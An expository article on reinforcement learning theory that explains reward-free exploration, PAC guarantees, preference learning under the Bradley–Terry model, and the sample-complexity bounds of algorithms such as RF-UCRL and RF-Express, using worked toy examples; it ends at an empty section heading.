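# Reward-free exploration as an oracle assumption in the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback

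## Environments, preferences and what an oracle assumption is

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The environment changes in response to its actions, and a number called the reward measures how well the program is doing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the program isn't given a reward but infers one from people's stated preferences between samples of its behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two 2011 papers on "preference-based reinforcement learning", a name theorists still use, and follows it through robotics and games to the training of large language models.

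Theorists want to know how much data such a method needs to reliably find good behaviour. Many of their theorems assume a subroutine, called an oracle, that explores the environment, and they count only the data used outside it. One of the more demanding assumptions of this kind is an oracle for reward-free exploration, which must gather enough data, before anyone has specified a reward, to find good behaviour for any reward specified later.

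### An environment with five states

The usual model of an environment is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states and A actions and runs in episodes of H steps. At each step the learner sees the current state and picks an action, and the next state follows at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function attaches a number, conventionally between 0 and 1, to every state and action, so an episode earns at most H in total. (Some papers let episodes run forever and discount later rewards, which changes the formulas more than the ideas.)

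*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with five states, s0 to s4, and two actions. The layout and the one-in-a-million chance below come from the paper, and the other numbers are only illustrative. Every episode starts in s0 and lasts two steps. Action a1 leads to s1 with probability 0.9 and to s3 with probability 0.1. Action a2 leads to s2 with probability one in a million and otherwise to s3. State s4 cannot be reached. At the second step, the learner receives a reward of 1 in s1, 0.5 in s3 and 0 elsewhere, whichever action it takes.

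A trajectory is the record of one episode, such as s0, a1, s1, a1. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state at each step. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. Always taking a1 has value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, the best available. Always taking a2 has value just under 0.5, and tossing a fair coin to choose between them has value about 0.725. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best, so the coin-toss policy is 0.25-optimal but not 0.1-optimal.

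In the example, changing the reward at s2 from 0 to 1 would raise the value of a2 by only a millionth, so a learner that never sees s2 loses almost no value. Swapping the rewards of s1 and s3 would make a2 the better action, with a value of nearly 1 against 0.55, even though the environment would be unchanged.

So far we have treated the probabilities as known. A learner has to estimate them by running episodes, and unlucky outcomes can always mislead it. The PAC ("probably approximately correct") criterion therefore requires the learner to return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ.

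A rough calculation shows how many episodes are enough. Suppose the learner tries each action n times from s0 and keeps the one with the higher average reward. If both averages lie within ε/2 of their expectations, its choice is ε-optimal. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, this condition fails with probability at most 4·exp(−nε²/2). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 877 tries of each action, or 1,754 episodes. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of episodes, to 7,012, while dividing δ by ten raises it only to 2,674.

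Testing policies one at a time like this is impractical in larger environments. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state at each step, so there are A^(SH) of them. That is 1,024 in the toy example, where only the first choice matters, and about 10^120 with 20 states, four actions and ten steps. Efficient algorithms use the same data to evaluate many policies, and the number of episodes they need grows only polynomially in S, A, H and 1/ε.

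"PAC" has had more than one meaning in this field. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) credits the version above to a 1994 paper by Fiechter and calls it best-policy identification. Much of the later literature uses "PAC" to mean a bound on how often the learner acts badly while it is still learning. RLHF theorems that assume a PAC oracle use Fiechter's sense, in which only the quality of the returned policy matters.

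### Learning the reward from comparisons

In RLHF, the learner still observes the states that follow its actions, but it receives no reward signal. In each round it runs two policies, shows a person the two resulting trajectories, and records which one the person prefers. It then estimates a reward function from these records and computes a policy for the estimated reward. Practical systems repeat this cycle many times, as in the generic algorithm in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, but algorithms in theory papers sometimes run it only once.

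A modest number of comparisons is not enough to estimate an arbitrary reward function, so many of the theorems assume that the reward is linear. The total reward of a trajectory τ is then r(τ) = ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩, the inner product of a known vector φ(τ) of d features and an unknown vector θ of d weights. In the toy example, the features could record where the episode ended, and θ would list the reward of each possible final state. With one feature for every state-action pair, the assumption excludes nothing, but d becomes large.

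The other standard assumption concerns the person. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(τ₂) − r(τ₁))),

where σ is the logistic function. Two equally good trajectories each win half the time. A trajectory through s1 (reward 1) beats one through s3 (reward 0.5) about 62% of the time.

Given such answers, the learner picks the θ that makes them most probable. Write x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂) for the difference in features of a pair, and y = 1 if the person preferred τ₁ and y = 0 otherwise. Maximum likelihood then means minimising

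−Σ [ y log σ(⟨θ, x⟩) + (1−y) log σ(−⟨θ, x⟩) ]

over all recorded comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Suppose that 622 of 1,000 comparisons favour the s1 trajectory over the s3 trajectory. The estimated gap in reward is ln(622/378), about 0.498, against a true gap of 0.5. Only gaps come out of this procedure. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward changes no answer, which does no harm, because it changes no policy's rank either.

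What the labels reveal about the reward depends on which trajectories the person sees. If every trajectory ends in s1 or s3, no number of labels gives any information about the reward of s2. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, formalize this dependence by bounding the squared error in θ along the directions that past comparisons have tested. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound grows in proportion to d and to a constant κ.

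That constant deserves some attention, because it can dwarf everything else in a theorem. Let R be the reward range, the largest possible gap between the total rewards of two trajectories. Then κ is the largest inverse slope of the preference curve over that range:

κ = max over |x| ≤ R of 1/σ′(x) = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

| Reward range R | κ | How often the person picks the worse trajectory at a gap of R |
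|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.09 | 27% |
| 5 | 150.4 | 0.67% |
| 10 | 22,028 | 0.0045% |

The last column shows where the trouble comes from. At a gap of 10 the worse trajectory wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 9 about once in 8,100. Telling the two gaps apart therefore takes tens of thousands of answers, nearly all of them identical. And a range of 10 is nothing exotic: with rewards of up to 1 per step, ten steps suffice. (A warning for anyone who checks the formula: Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define κ the same way but print a closed form with 2R in the exponents. At R = 5 that would give 22,028, where their own definition gives 150.)

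Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the exponential growth comes from a weakness in earlier algorithms, which often compare a good response with a much worse one and so learn little from the resulting preference. Their algorithm periodically replaces the comparison policy with a better one, and the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially in the reward range. They prove this for language models, where the learner responds to prompts and does not face the kind of unknown environment described above. Most bounds for general MDPs still depend on κ.

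A perfectly consistent person is harder to learn from than a noisy one. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) require the slope of the preference curve to stay above some positive α, which plays the role of 1/κ, and they prove that without such a lower bound the best policy can be impossible to identify. If someone always picks the better trajectory, their answers show how the trajectories rank but not how far apart they are. Whether a middling outcome is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst depends on those distances, which the learner has to infer from the noise in human answers.

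### Episodes and queries

An RLHF algorithm uses environment episodes, each a single run of a policy, and preference queries, each a request for a person to compare two trajectories. Wang and colleagues use "sample complexity" only for the number of episodes and "query complexity" for the number of queries. Zhan and colleagues also count trajectory pairs and human labels separately. Older analyses often gave one number for both, because their algorithms asked for a label after every pair of episodes.

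The number of episodes a learner needs depends on how hard the environment is to explore, which involves S, A and H, or whatever replaces them when the state space is too large to count. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on how complicated the reward is, and hence on d and κ. Labels also require a person, who gets tired and expects payment, whereas a simulator can run episodes continuously. The two numbers are not wholly independent, though. Wang and colleagues require the person to compare only trajectories that the algorithm has generated, since people may judge synthetic ones badly, so even a theorem about labels assumes some episodes.

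This is why a theorem may bound the queries and leave the episodes to a subroutine. Exploration with an ordinary reward already has a large literature, with different algorithms for different classes of environment. An author who assumes "some algorithm that explores well" gets one theorem that covers all of those classes and improves whenever the exploration results improve. But the assumption can hide a large number of episodes. Suppose a theorem guarantees success after 10,000 queries, with one call to the subroutine before each. If a call takes 1,754 episodes, as in the toy calculation, and the calls share no data, the queries need about 17.5 million episodes in total, which the theorem's bound of 10,000 does not count.

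### Three things called an oracle

In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a procedure with a stated guarantee that a proof uses without specifying how the procedure works. A theorem that assumes an oracle applies to a given environment only if someone can supply a procedure that meets the guarantee there. The resources that procedure uses are in addition to those the theorem counts.

The RLHF literature uses "oracle" for quite different things, sometimes within a single paper. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, for example, refer to a "preference oracle" (a human), a "PAC-RL oracle" (a learning algorithm) and an "exact maximization oracle" (a pure computation).

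Wang and colleagues call the human a comparison oracle. The oracle takes two trajectories and returns one noisy answer, with the probability given by the preference model. This assumes that people's mistakes follow a known curve. Each call counts as one preference query.

An optimisation oracle, by contrast, needs neither people nor episodes. It receives a fully specified problem and returns the solution, so assuming one hides the computing time needed to solve it. The most common task is planning, which means computing a policy from data or a model with no further episodes. This is easy in a small MDP, where one can work backwards from the last step, but it may be hard when the state space is huge. In *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rank several such oracles by how many supervised-learning problems the best known methods must solve to imitate them. Evaluating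 a fixed policy requires the fewest. Finding the best policy for a given model requires more, and finding the best over every model that fits the data requires more still. They note that the last two kinds of oracle can be NP-hard in general, which means that probably no efficient method handles every case.

Hard optimisation problems can arise in small environments too. The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues repeatedly selects the pair of policies whose expected features differ most in the directions tested least so far, which requires an exact maximum over all pairs. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object that maximising this type of exploration bonus is intractable even with finitely many states, citing a 2021 result by Efroni, Merlis and Mannor. If they are right, an algorithm can have excellent bounds on both episodes and queries and still be impossible to run at scale.

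The remaining oracle, the reinforcement learning oracle, does run episodes in the environment. The weaker version, a PAC oracle, takes one reward function and, with high probability, returns a near-optimal policy for it. The stronger version, a reward-free oracle, explores without a reward function and, with high probability, collects enough information to compute a near-optimal policy for every reward function that might be specified later. Zhan and colleagues assume a reward-free oracle and call it "mild". Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume a PAC oracle, call it "relatively mild", and give reward-free algorithms as an example of something stronger.

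## What reward-free exploration guarantees and how it is achieved

Whether a reward-free oracle is a mild assumption depends on what it must deliver and how many episodes the known algorithms need to deliver it. Jin and colleagues, who set up the problem in its present form, split learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner runs K episodes without a reward, choosing a policy before each one, and records the states it visits and the actions it takes. In the planning phase, it must use that record alone to compute a good policy for each reward function it is given, however many there are. Whoever supplies the rewards may choose each one after seeing the learner's earlier policies, or may search the data for a reward that exposes a gap in it. The theory measures an algorithm's efficiency only by K, the number of exploration episodes it needs.

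Kaufmann and colleagues put the requirement into a formula. (This is Emilie Kaufmann's group, which wrote *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*. A different Kaufmann led the RLHF survey.) Write V(π, r) for the value of policy π under reward r, V*(r) for the best achievable value, and π̂_r for the policy that the learner computes for r from its data. An algorithm meets the reward-free guarantee with accuracy ε and failure probability δ if

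P( for every reward function r: V*(r) − V(π̂_r, r) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a single run of the exploration phase supports every reward function. A run counts as a failure if there is any reward it does not support. A weaker guarantee would bound the probability of failure for each reward separately. Different rewards could then fail on different runs, and someone who had seen the data could pick a reward for which that run had failed.

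The terminology varies more than the formula does. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, use "reward-free exploration" for any method that ignores the environment's reward when choosing actions, including random wandering. Most such methods have no guarantee of this kind. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, use "reward-agnostic" for an easier version of the task, in which the later reward comes from a fixed class of limited size. Zhan and colleagues use "reward-agnostic" for choosing which trajectories to show to people.

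### Infinitely many rewards, finitely many episodes

It may seem that infinitely many rewards should take infinitely many episodes. The five-state environment shows why they don't. (The calculations for that environment aren't in the papers. They come from applying standard inequalities, or the published formulas, to its numbers.)

Suppose the learner tries each action n times from s0 and records how often it ends up in each of s1 to s4. It then estimates a policy's value by using these frequencies in place of the true probabilities. The error is a weighted sum of the rewards at the end states, so it is largest when each reward is either 0 or 1. Such a reward picks out a group of end states, and there are only 14 such groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all four. So if the recorded frequency of every group is within 0.05 of its probability under every action, the learner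 knows the value of every policy under every reward to within 0.05, which is accurate enough to find 0.1-optimal policies.

Hoeffding's inequality implies that the frequencies miss this target for at least one action with probability at most 28·exp(−n/200). For δ = 0.05, the learner needs n = 1,266 tries of each action, or 2,532 episodes, compared with 1,754 for a single known reward. With k possible next states there are about 2^k groups, but the probability of missing the target for any one group falls exponentially in n, so n has to grow only in proportion to k.

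### Getting to the states that matter

In this environment the learner starts one step away from every state. In an environment with more steps, it must first learn how to reach the states whose transitions it has to estimate. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a later reward can put all its weight on a state that the exploration phase visited too rarely. But the learner can't visit every state often, because some are almost unreachable whatever it does.

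Jin and colleagues therefore call a state significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least η. (They write δ for this threshold, but here δ already denotes the failure probability.) In the five-state example, with η = 10⁻⁵, s1 and s3 are significant, but s2 and s4 are not, because s2 has only a one-in-a-million chance of being reached and s4 is unreachable.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm learns to reach the significant states one at a time. For each state s and step h, it defines a reward that is 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. A policy's value under this reward is the probability that it is in s at step h, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm given this reward learns how to get there. Jin and colleagues use EULER (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) and run it for N₀ episodes on each of the SH rewards.

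Each run of EULER returns all N₀ policies it used. The algorithm edits each of them to pick its action uniformly at random in state s at step h, then pools the policies from all SH runs. It then runs N new episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the pool, and these N trajectories are the dataset. The algorithm discards the trajectories from the EULER runs.

Write P_π(s, a, h) for the probability that policy π visits s at step h and takes action a there, and μ(s, a, h) for the same probability in an episode of the final dataset. If N₀ is large enough, then with high probability, for every policy π, every action a and every significant state s,

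P_π(s, a, h) / μ(s, a, h) ≤ 2SAH.

So the data visit each significant state and action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as the policy that goes there most. The 2 appears because the policies from the run for s and h reach the state, on average, at least half as often as the best policy does. They then take each action with probability 1/A, and each episode uses a policy from that run with probability 1/(SH). In the five-state example, 2SAH is 40. Some policy reaches s1 with probability 0.9, so on average at least 2.25% of the episodes in the dataset, or 225 out of 10,000, visit s1 and take any given action there.

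Almost any algorithm with a PAC or regret guarantee could take EULER's place in principle, but it would cost more. Let λ be the highest probability with which any policy reaches s at step h. A typical guarantee says that the learned policies fall short of the best value by something of order 1/√N₀, however little reward there is to earn. To bring that below λ/2, the learner would need a number of episodes proportional to 1/λ². EULER's guarantee tightens when the best achievable value is small, and here that value is λ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall is at most

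√(SAHλ/N₀) + S²AH⁴/N₀,

and an N₀ of order S²AH⁴/λ is enough to bring this below λ/2. For a state that the learner can reach once in a thousand episodes, the difference between 1/λ and 1/λ² is a factor of a thousand.

### From an accurate model to good policies

The planning phase first estimates the probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s at step h as the fraction of times the dataset shows this action, state and step leading to s′. Given a reward, any planner can then use this estimated model. Value iteration, which works backwards from the last step, finds the model's optimal policy exactly.

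Jin and colleagues also analyse natural policy gradient, which is closer to methods used in practice. It starts from random actions and repeatedly multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its estimated value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. They show that 4H³ log(A)/ε² rounds are enough to find an ε-optimal policy in the model. With ten steps, four actions and ε = 0.1, this is about 555,000 rounds, which take computation but no additional episodes.

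But a policy that is good in the estimated model may not be good in the environment. Jin and colleagues connect the two through what might be called uniform policy evaluation. Let V̂(π, r) be the value of π under r in the estimated model, and suppose that

|V̂(π, r) − V(π, r)| ≤ ε for every policy π and every reward r.

Take any reward r. Let π* be the truly optimal policy for it, and π̂ the policy that the planner returns, which is within ε of the best in the model. Then

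V(π*, r) − V(π̂, r) = [V(π*, r) − V̂(π*, r)] + [V̂(π*, r) − V̂(π̂, r)] + [V̂(π̂, r) − V(π̂, r)].

The outer brackets are evaluation errors, each at most ε by assumption. The middle bracket is the optimisation error. It is also at most ε, because π* can't score higher in the model than the model's best policy, and π̂ scores within ε of that policy. The returned policy is therefore within 3ε of optimal.

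With an exact planner, the middle term is zero and the total is 2ε, which is why evaluation errors of 0.05 were small enough for 0.1-optimal policies in the toy calculation. Running the whole algorithm with ε/3 reduces the total from 3ε to ε, but multiplies any 1/ε² term in the bound on the number of episodes by nine. The argument doesn't depend on the number of rewards or how they were chosen. It needs the evaluation bound to hold for every policy, because π̂ depends on the data and on a reward that was unknown when the learner collected the data.

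It remains to show that the estimated model evaluates every policy this well, even though it may be very inaccurate at states like s2. The gap between V̂(π, r) and V(π, r) is at most the sum, over the H steps of an episode, of the model's average error in predicting the value of the next state. Each average is over the states that π visits in the true environment. A state that π almost never visits therefore adds almost nothing to the bound, however wrong the model is about it.

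A prediction of this kind can be off by at most H. Each step has at most S insignificant states, and π reaches each with probability below η. Together they add at most HSη to the error per step, or H²Sη over the episode. Jin and colleagues set η = ε/(2SH²), which makes this total ε/2. In the five-state example with ε = 0.1, the threshold η is 0.0025. The one-in-a-million state s2 would be significant only if ε were 0.00004 or less.

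For the significant states, the error bound follows from the coverage ratio. The learner can measure its model's prediction error on the states its own data visit, where the average squared error is of order H²S/N. Another policy visits the significant states at most 2SAH times as often as the data do, so its average squared error there is at most of order SAH × H²S/N. Taking the square root and summing over the H steps gives a total error of order √(H⁵S²A/N). Bringing this below ε/2 requires N of order H⁵S²A/ε².

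One of the two factors of S comes from the coverage ratio. The other arises for the same reason as the 14 groups of end states, which is that the estimated transitions must be accurate for every value function a later reward could produce. The logarithm of the number of meaningfully different value functions grows in proportion to S. Jin and colleagues also prove that no reward-free algorithm can avoid the S² factor.

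### A lower-order term that isn't small

Adding the EULER runs gives the complete bound. Ignoring logarithms, the number of exploration episodes is of order

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε.

The second term is the price of learning to reach the states. Each of the SH runs needs about S²AH⁴/η episodes, and η is ε/(2SH²). (The term is easy to misquote. Kaufmann and colleagues print it once with ε² in the denominator, and a later comparison table has S² in place of S⁴.)

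Theorists call the second term in the bound "lower-order" because it grows more slowly than the leading term as ε shrinks, and abstracts usually omit it. But it is smaller than the leading term only when ε is below about 1/(S²H²). With 20 states and ten steps, that threshold is 0.000025, on a scale where an episode can earn up to 10. At ε = 0.1, the lower-order term is 4,000 times the leading one. These are upper bounds with the constants left out, so the algorithm may do better, but the leading term alone, H⁵S²A/ε², is a poor guide to how much exploration is needed at any accuracy a practical user would want.

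The older alternatives appear to need even more episodes. Jin and colleagues analyze a version of RMAX, a well-known algorithm from 2002, that rewards the learner only for entering states it has not yet seen often enough. Their bound is of order H¹¹S²A/ε³, and it grows in proportion to 1/δ, whereas the bounds above grow only with log(1/δ). For a method that looks for the policy with the most evenly spread visits, their bound grows as S⁵. They claim only that this many episodes would suffice, but Ridel and Cohen later cite the calculation as if it showed that the method requires S⁵.

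### Exploring where the model could be most wrong

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the excess powers of H in Jin and colleagues' bound to their algorithm learning to reach one state at a time. Kaufmann and colleagues drop the made-up rewards. The proof only requires every policy's evaluation error to be small, so their algorithm, RF-UCRL, computes an upper bound on that error and explores to shrink it.

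For each state s, action a and step h, let n be the number of visits so far and p̂ the estimated transition probabilities. Working backwards from the last step, RF-UCRL computes

E_h(s, a) = min{ H − h, (H − h)·√(2β/n) + Σ p̂(s′|s, a) · max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b) },

where the sum runs over next states s′ and E is zero beyond step H. The square-root term covers the error from misjudging this one transition, with H − h as the most reward that could still follow. The confidence factor β grows in proportion to S and only logarithmically with n. The sum carries back the errors that could arise later in the episode. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, E bounds the evaluation error of every policy under every reward. No reward appears in the recursion, so the learner can compute it while it explores.

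In each episode, RF-UCRL takes the action with the largest E in every state. This leads it towards states where its uncertainty could cause the largest errors. The recursion weights each next state by the estimated probability of reaching it, so the algorithm needs no separate threshold of significance. It stops when the largest E at the initial state is at most ε/2. The planner here is exact, so the only errors left are two evaluation errors of at most ε/2 each, and the policy it computes for any reward is ε-optimal.

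The number of episodes is of order (SAH⁴/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S), which removes one factor of H from the leading term and eliminates the S⁴ term. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode, H³ replaces H⁴. Fiechter's 1994 algorithm, which introduced the PAC criterion for a returned policy, explored in nearly the same way. It was designed to find a good policy for one reward, but the index that guided its exploration also contained no reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note some gaps in its original confidence argument and close them in their own analysis.

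An adaptive stopping rule can end exploration much earlier than the theoretical bound guarantees. For the five-state environment with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Kaufmann and colleagues' theorem guarantees that RF-UCRL stops within about 2.2 billion episodes. The stopping rule would end the run after about 75,700, because it depends on the error bound the learner has actually reached. That is still about thirty times the 2,532 episodes given by the direct calculation, mainly because β has to hold at every sample size and for every possible next state. Jin and colleagues' algorithm has no such rule and needs N₀ and N in advance. Their theorem gives both only up to unspecified constants, so Kaufmann and colleagues left the algorithm out of their experiments.

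One of those experiments used a corridor of 31 positions, with the learner starting in the middle and each episode lasting 20 steps. One move in ten went the wrong way, and the only reward was at the right-hand end. A learner that moved at random never got to either end. RF-UCRL, which didn't know where the reward was, explored the whole corridor. Its estimate of the best achievable value was nearly as accurate as that of a learner which could sample any position and action at will. A sister algorithm that did see the reward, BPI-UCRL, spent most of its time on the right-hand side and met its stopping rule after far fewer samples. The two algorithms have the same worst-case bound in that paper, so the bound doesn't capture the advantage of knowing the reward. (For these runs the experimenters dropped the cap of H − h from the formula for E, which leaves the bound valid and worked better in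 practice.)

### A sharper rate and its constants

Ménard, Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, removed another factor of H with an algorithm called RF-Express. It has the same structure as RF-UCRL, with a different quantity in place of E:

W_h(s, a) = min{ H, 15H²·β/n + (1 + 1/H) · Σ p̂(s′|s, a) · max_b W_{h+1}(s′, b) }.

RF-Express uses a bonus of β/n where RF-UCRL uses √(β/n), because W tracks squared errors. The error of an average shrinks like 1/√n, so its square shrinks like 1/n. The evaluation error of any policy under any reward is at most 3e√W + W, where e is 2.718… and W is the largest value at the initial state. RF-Express therefore adds up squares along the episode and takes the root once, at the end. It stops when this bound falls to ε/2. It also moves on to other states and actions sooner than RF-UCRL, since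 one more visit to a state and action lowers their bonus by a larger fraction.

The saving comes from a limit on the variance of an episode's total reward. The total lies between 0 and H, so its variance can't exceed H². That variance is the sum of the contributions from the individual steps, so the H steps can't all contribute as much as a single step could in the worst case. RF-UCRL allows for the worst case at every step. Earlier work used the limit on total variance when the reward was known, by estimating the variances from data. In reward-free exploration the learner can't do that, because the variances depend on a reward it hasn't seen. Ménard and colleagues instead bound how far the estimated transition probabilities can be from the true ones, and from that they derive a variance bound that holds for all rewards simultaneously.

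The resulting number of episodes is of order (H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S). Ménard and colleagues expected that no algorithm could improve on H³ when transition probabilities differ between steps, but the lower bound available in 2020 scaled only as H². Ridel and Cohen proved a matching lower bound in 2026, so the rate is known to be optimal up to logarithmic factors.

An optimal rate describes only how the bound grows, however, and the constant in this theorem is about 2.25 million before it is multiplied by a squared logarithm. In the five-state environment, RF-Express couldn't stop before running more than 370 million episodes, compared with 75,700 for RF-UCRL. With only two steps per episode, there is almost no factor of H to save, so the example is about as unfavourable to RF-Express as possible. Even so, the exponent is a poor basis for choosing a reward-free subroutine to run on a small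 problem.

Later work has focused on other parts of the bound. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches the same leading rate with an exploration scheme that also handles small classes of rewards. Its bound for small classes has a large lower-order term because the scheme, like that of Jin and colleagues, runs a standard algorithm repeatedly. Ridel and Cohen replace the repeated runs with a single run of an online learning procedure.

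Their starting point is a neat argument that one policy can cover everything. Suppose every state and action is reachable at every step, and let μ* be the visit probabilities of the policy that maximises Σ log μ(s, a, h). At the maximum, no small shift towards another policy π can raise the sum. Written out, that condition says

Σ P_π(s, a, h) / μ*(s, a, h) ≤ SAH for every policy π.

Each ratio in the sum is then at most SAH, half the bound that Jin and colleagues get from their pool of policies. Finding this policy exactly would require the true transition probabilities, so the algorithm approximates the policy as it learns and treats hard-to-reach states separately.

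The table gives the bounds for transition probabilities that may differ between steps. The last column gives their values for 20 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. These omitted factors differ widely between the rows, so the values show how the bounds scale, not how many episodes are needed.

| Analysis | Order of the number of episodes | Formula evaluated |
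|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2020 | H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, 2020 | H⁴S²A/ε² | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Ménard and colleagues, 2020 | H³S²A/ε² | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| Ridel and Cohen, 2026 | H³S²A/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 3.2 × 10⁸ |

Other papers may state these results with smaller powers of H. For example, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* lists RF-UCRL with H² and RF-Express with H, because it scales rewards so that a whole episode earns at most 1. Multiplying its figures by H² converts them to the convention used here.

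*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) offers a natural way to interpret the remaining S². It shows that a learner that knows M reward functions in advance needs on the order of SAH³·log(M)/ε² episodes to find a good policy for each. In this bound, log M replaces the second S of the reward-free bound, so the two bounds are about equal when M is around e^S. Beyond that point, the learner may as well prepare for every possible reward function.

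### What the guarantee leaves out

The criterion does not measure how much reward the learner earns while it explores. In the toy calculation, the learner spends half of its 2,532 episodes on each action. Under the original reward it earns an average of 0.725 per episode when it could have earned 0.95, so it gives up about 570 units of reward in total. This loss does not matter in a simulator. On a physical robot, an algorithm that steers toward whatever is most uncertain may do real damage, and the theorems do not limit that damage.

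The learner also does not end up with an accurate model of the whole environment. For an untried state and action, both RF-UCRL and RF-Express assign equal probability to every next state. The guarantee covers only value from the start of an episode, so a policy can meet it and still act badly in s2, which is rarely reached. If the environment later changed so that s2 became easy to reach, the old data would be of little help.

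Finally, reward-free exploration doesn't identify the reward. Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward is usually not the hard part, because a learner that visits every significant state often enough can observe the rewards there. That holds when the environment displays rewards, but in RLHF the reward has to be learned separately from people's answers. If the estimated reward gives the value of every policy to within ζ, then a policy that is ε-optimal for the estimate is within ε + 2ζ of optimal for the true reward, by the same three-bracket argument as before. With ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.2, this bound allows a loss of 0.5, and even unlimited exploration could only lower it to 0.4.

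## Why a reward-free guarantee is stronger than a PAC guarantee

A PAC oracle receives a reward function r, explores, and returns a policy π̂ such that

P( V*(r) − V(π̂, r) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A PAC algorithm must return a near-optimal policy with high probability for each reward function r, but any one run deals with a single r. The reward-free guarantee puts "for every reward function" inside the probability, so a single run must, with high probability, work for all reward functions at once. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two definitions and called the reward-free problem harder, though they put a question mark after "harder".

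A reward-free guarantee is harder to achieve than a PAC guarantee because one run must serve all rewards, including any that somebody picks after seeing the data, and because the learner must collect its data before it knows where the reward is. In the best worst-case bounds, nearly all the extra samples are needed to serve all rewards at once. Not knowing the reward in advance requires few extra samples by itself, but this difference explains why data from a PAC run are often useless for anything else.

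### One reward at a time, or all at once

A small example shows how much "for each reward, with high probability" and "with high probability, for all rewards" can differ. (This example and the one in the next part are illustrations, not taken from the papers.) Suppose action a1 leads to one of 1,000 equally likely end states, and action a2 always leads to a separate state called home. The learner tries a1 one hundred times. Given a reward, it estimates the value of a1 as the average reward of the end states it reached, and picks a1 if that average exceeds the reward at home.

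If any reward between 0 and 1 is fixed for each state before the learner starts, the learner can lose more than 0.2 only by misjudging a1 by more than 0.2 in one particular direction. After 100 tries, the probability of this is at most exp(−8), or about 0.03%, by Hoeffding's inequality. So for each such reward, the learner finds a 0.2-optimal policy more than 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose someone sets the reward after seeing the 100 outcomes. They give 1 to every end state that appears in the data, 0 to every other end state and 0.5 to home. In the data a1 always earns 1, so the learner picks it. But at most 100 of the 1,000 end states have reward 1, so the true value of a1 is at most 0.1, at least 0.4 less than the value of home. Such a reward exists for every dataset the learner could have collected, so the probability that the learner comes within 0.2 of optimal for every reward is zero.

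This matters even without an adversary if the reward depends on the data, as it does when a learner estimates the reward from trajectories in the same dataset. If the guarantee fails for each reward on a fixed list of N with probability at most δ/N, then the probability that it fails for any of them is at most δ, so the reward can be chosen from the list after seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of tries needed grows only with log N. The difficulty in the example is that there are 2^1000 possible rewards, one for every subset of 1,000 end states.

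### Data gathered with one reward in mind

Suppose next that an episode begins in a hallway with a room on either side. Each room has two doors, one leading to a prize state and the other to an empty state. The learner knows all of this except which door is which. Reward r₁ is 1 in the left room's prize state and 0 everywhere else, and r₂ is defined the same way for the right room.

A PAC learner with reward r₁ goes left and opens a door. That one episode reveals where the left-hand prize is, so the learner can return a policy that is certain to be optimal for r₁, but its dataset contains no visit to the room on the right.

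The data fit two environments equally well, one with the prize behind door A and one with it behind door B. Any policy the planner returns for r₂ opens door A with some probability p. Its value under r₂ is at most p in one environment and at most 1 − p in the other, so in at least one of them it falls short of the best value by 0.5 or more. More episodes in the left-hand room would not help. The PAC oracle has still met its guarantee, because the guarantee covers only r₁.

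A learner without a reward would try one door in each room, which takes two episodes. It could then plan for any reward. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about real algorithms: data collected for one task may under-explore regions that matter only to other tasks. Running the PAC oracle again with r₂ would solve the problem, but each new reward would require another run.

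### Turning a reward-free oracle into a PAC oracle

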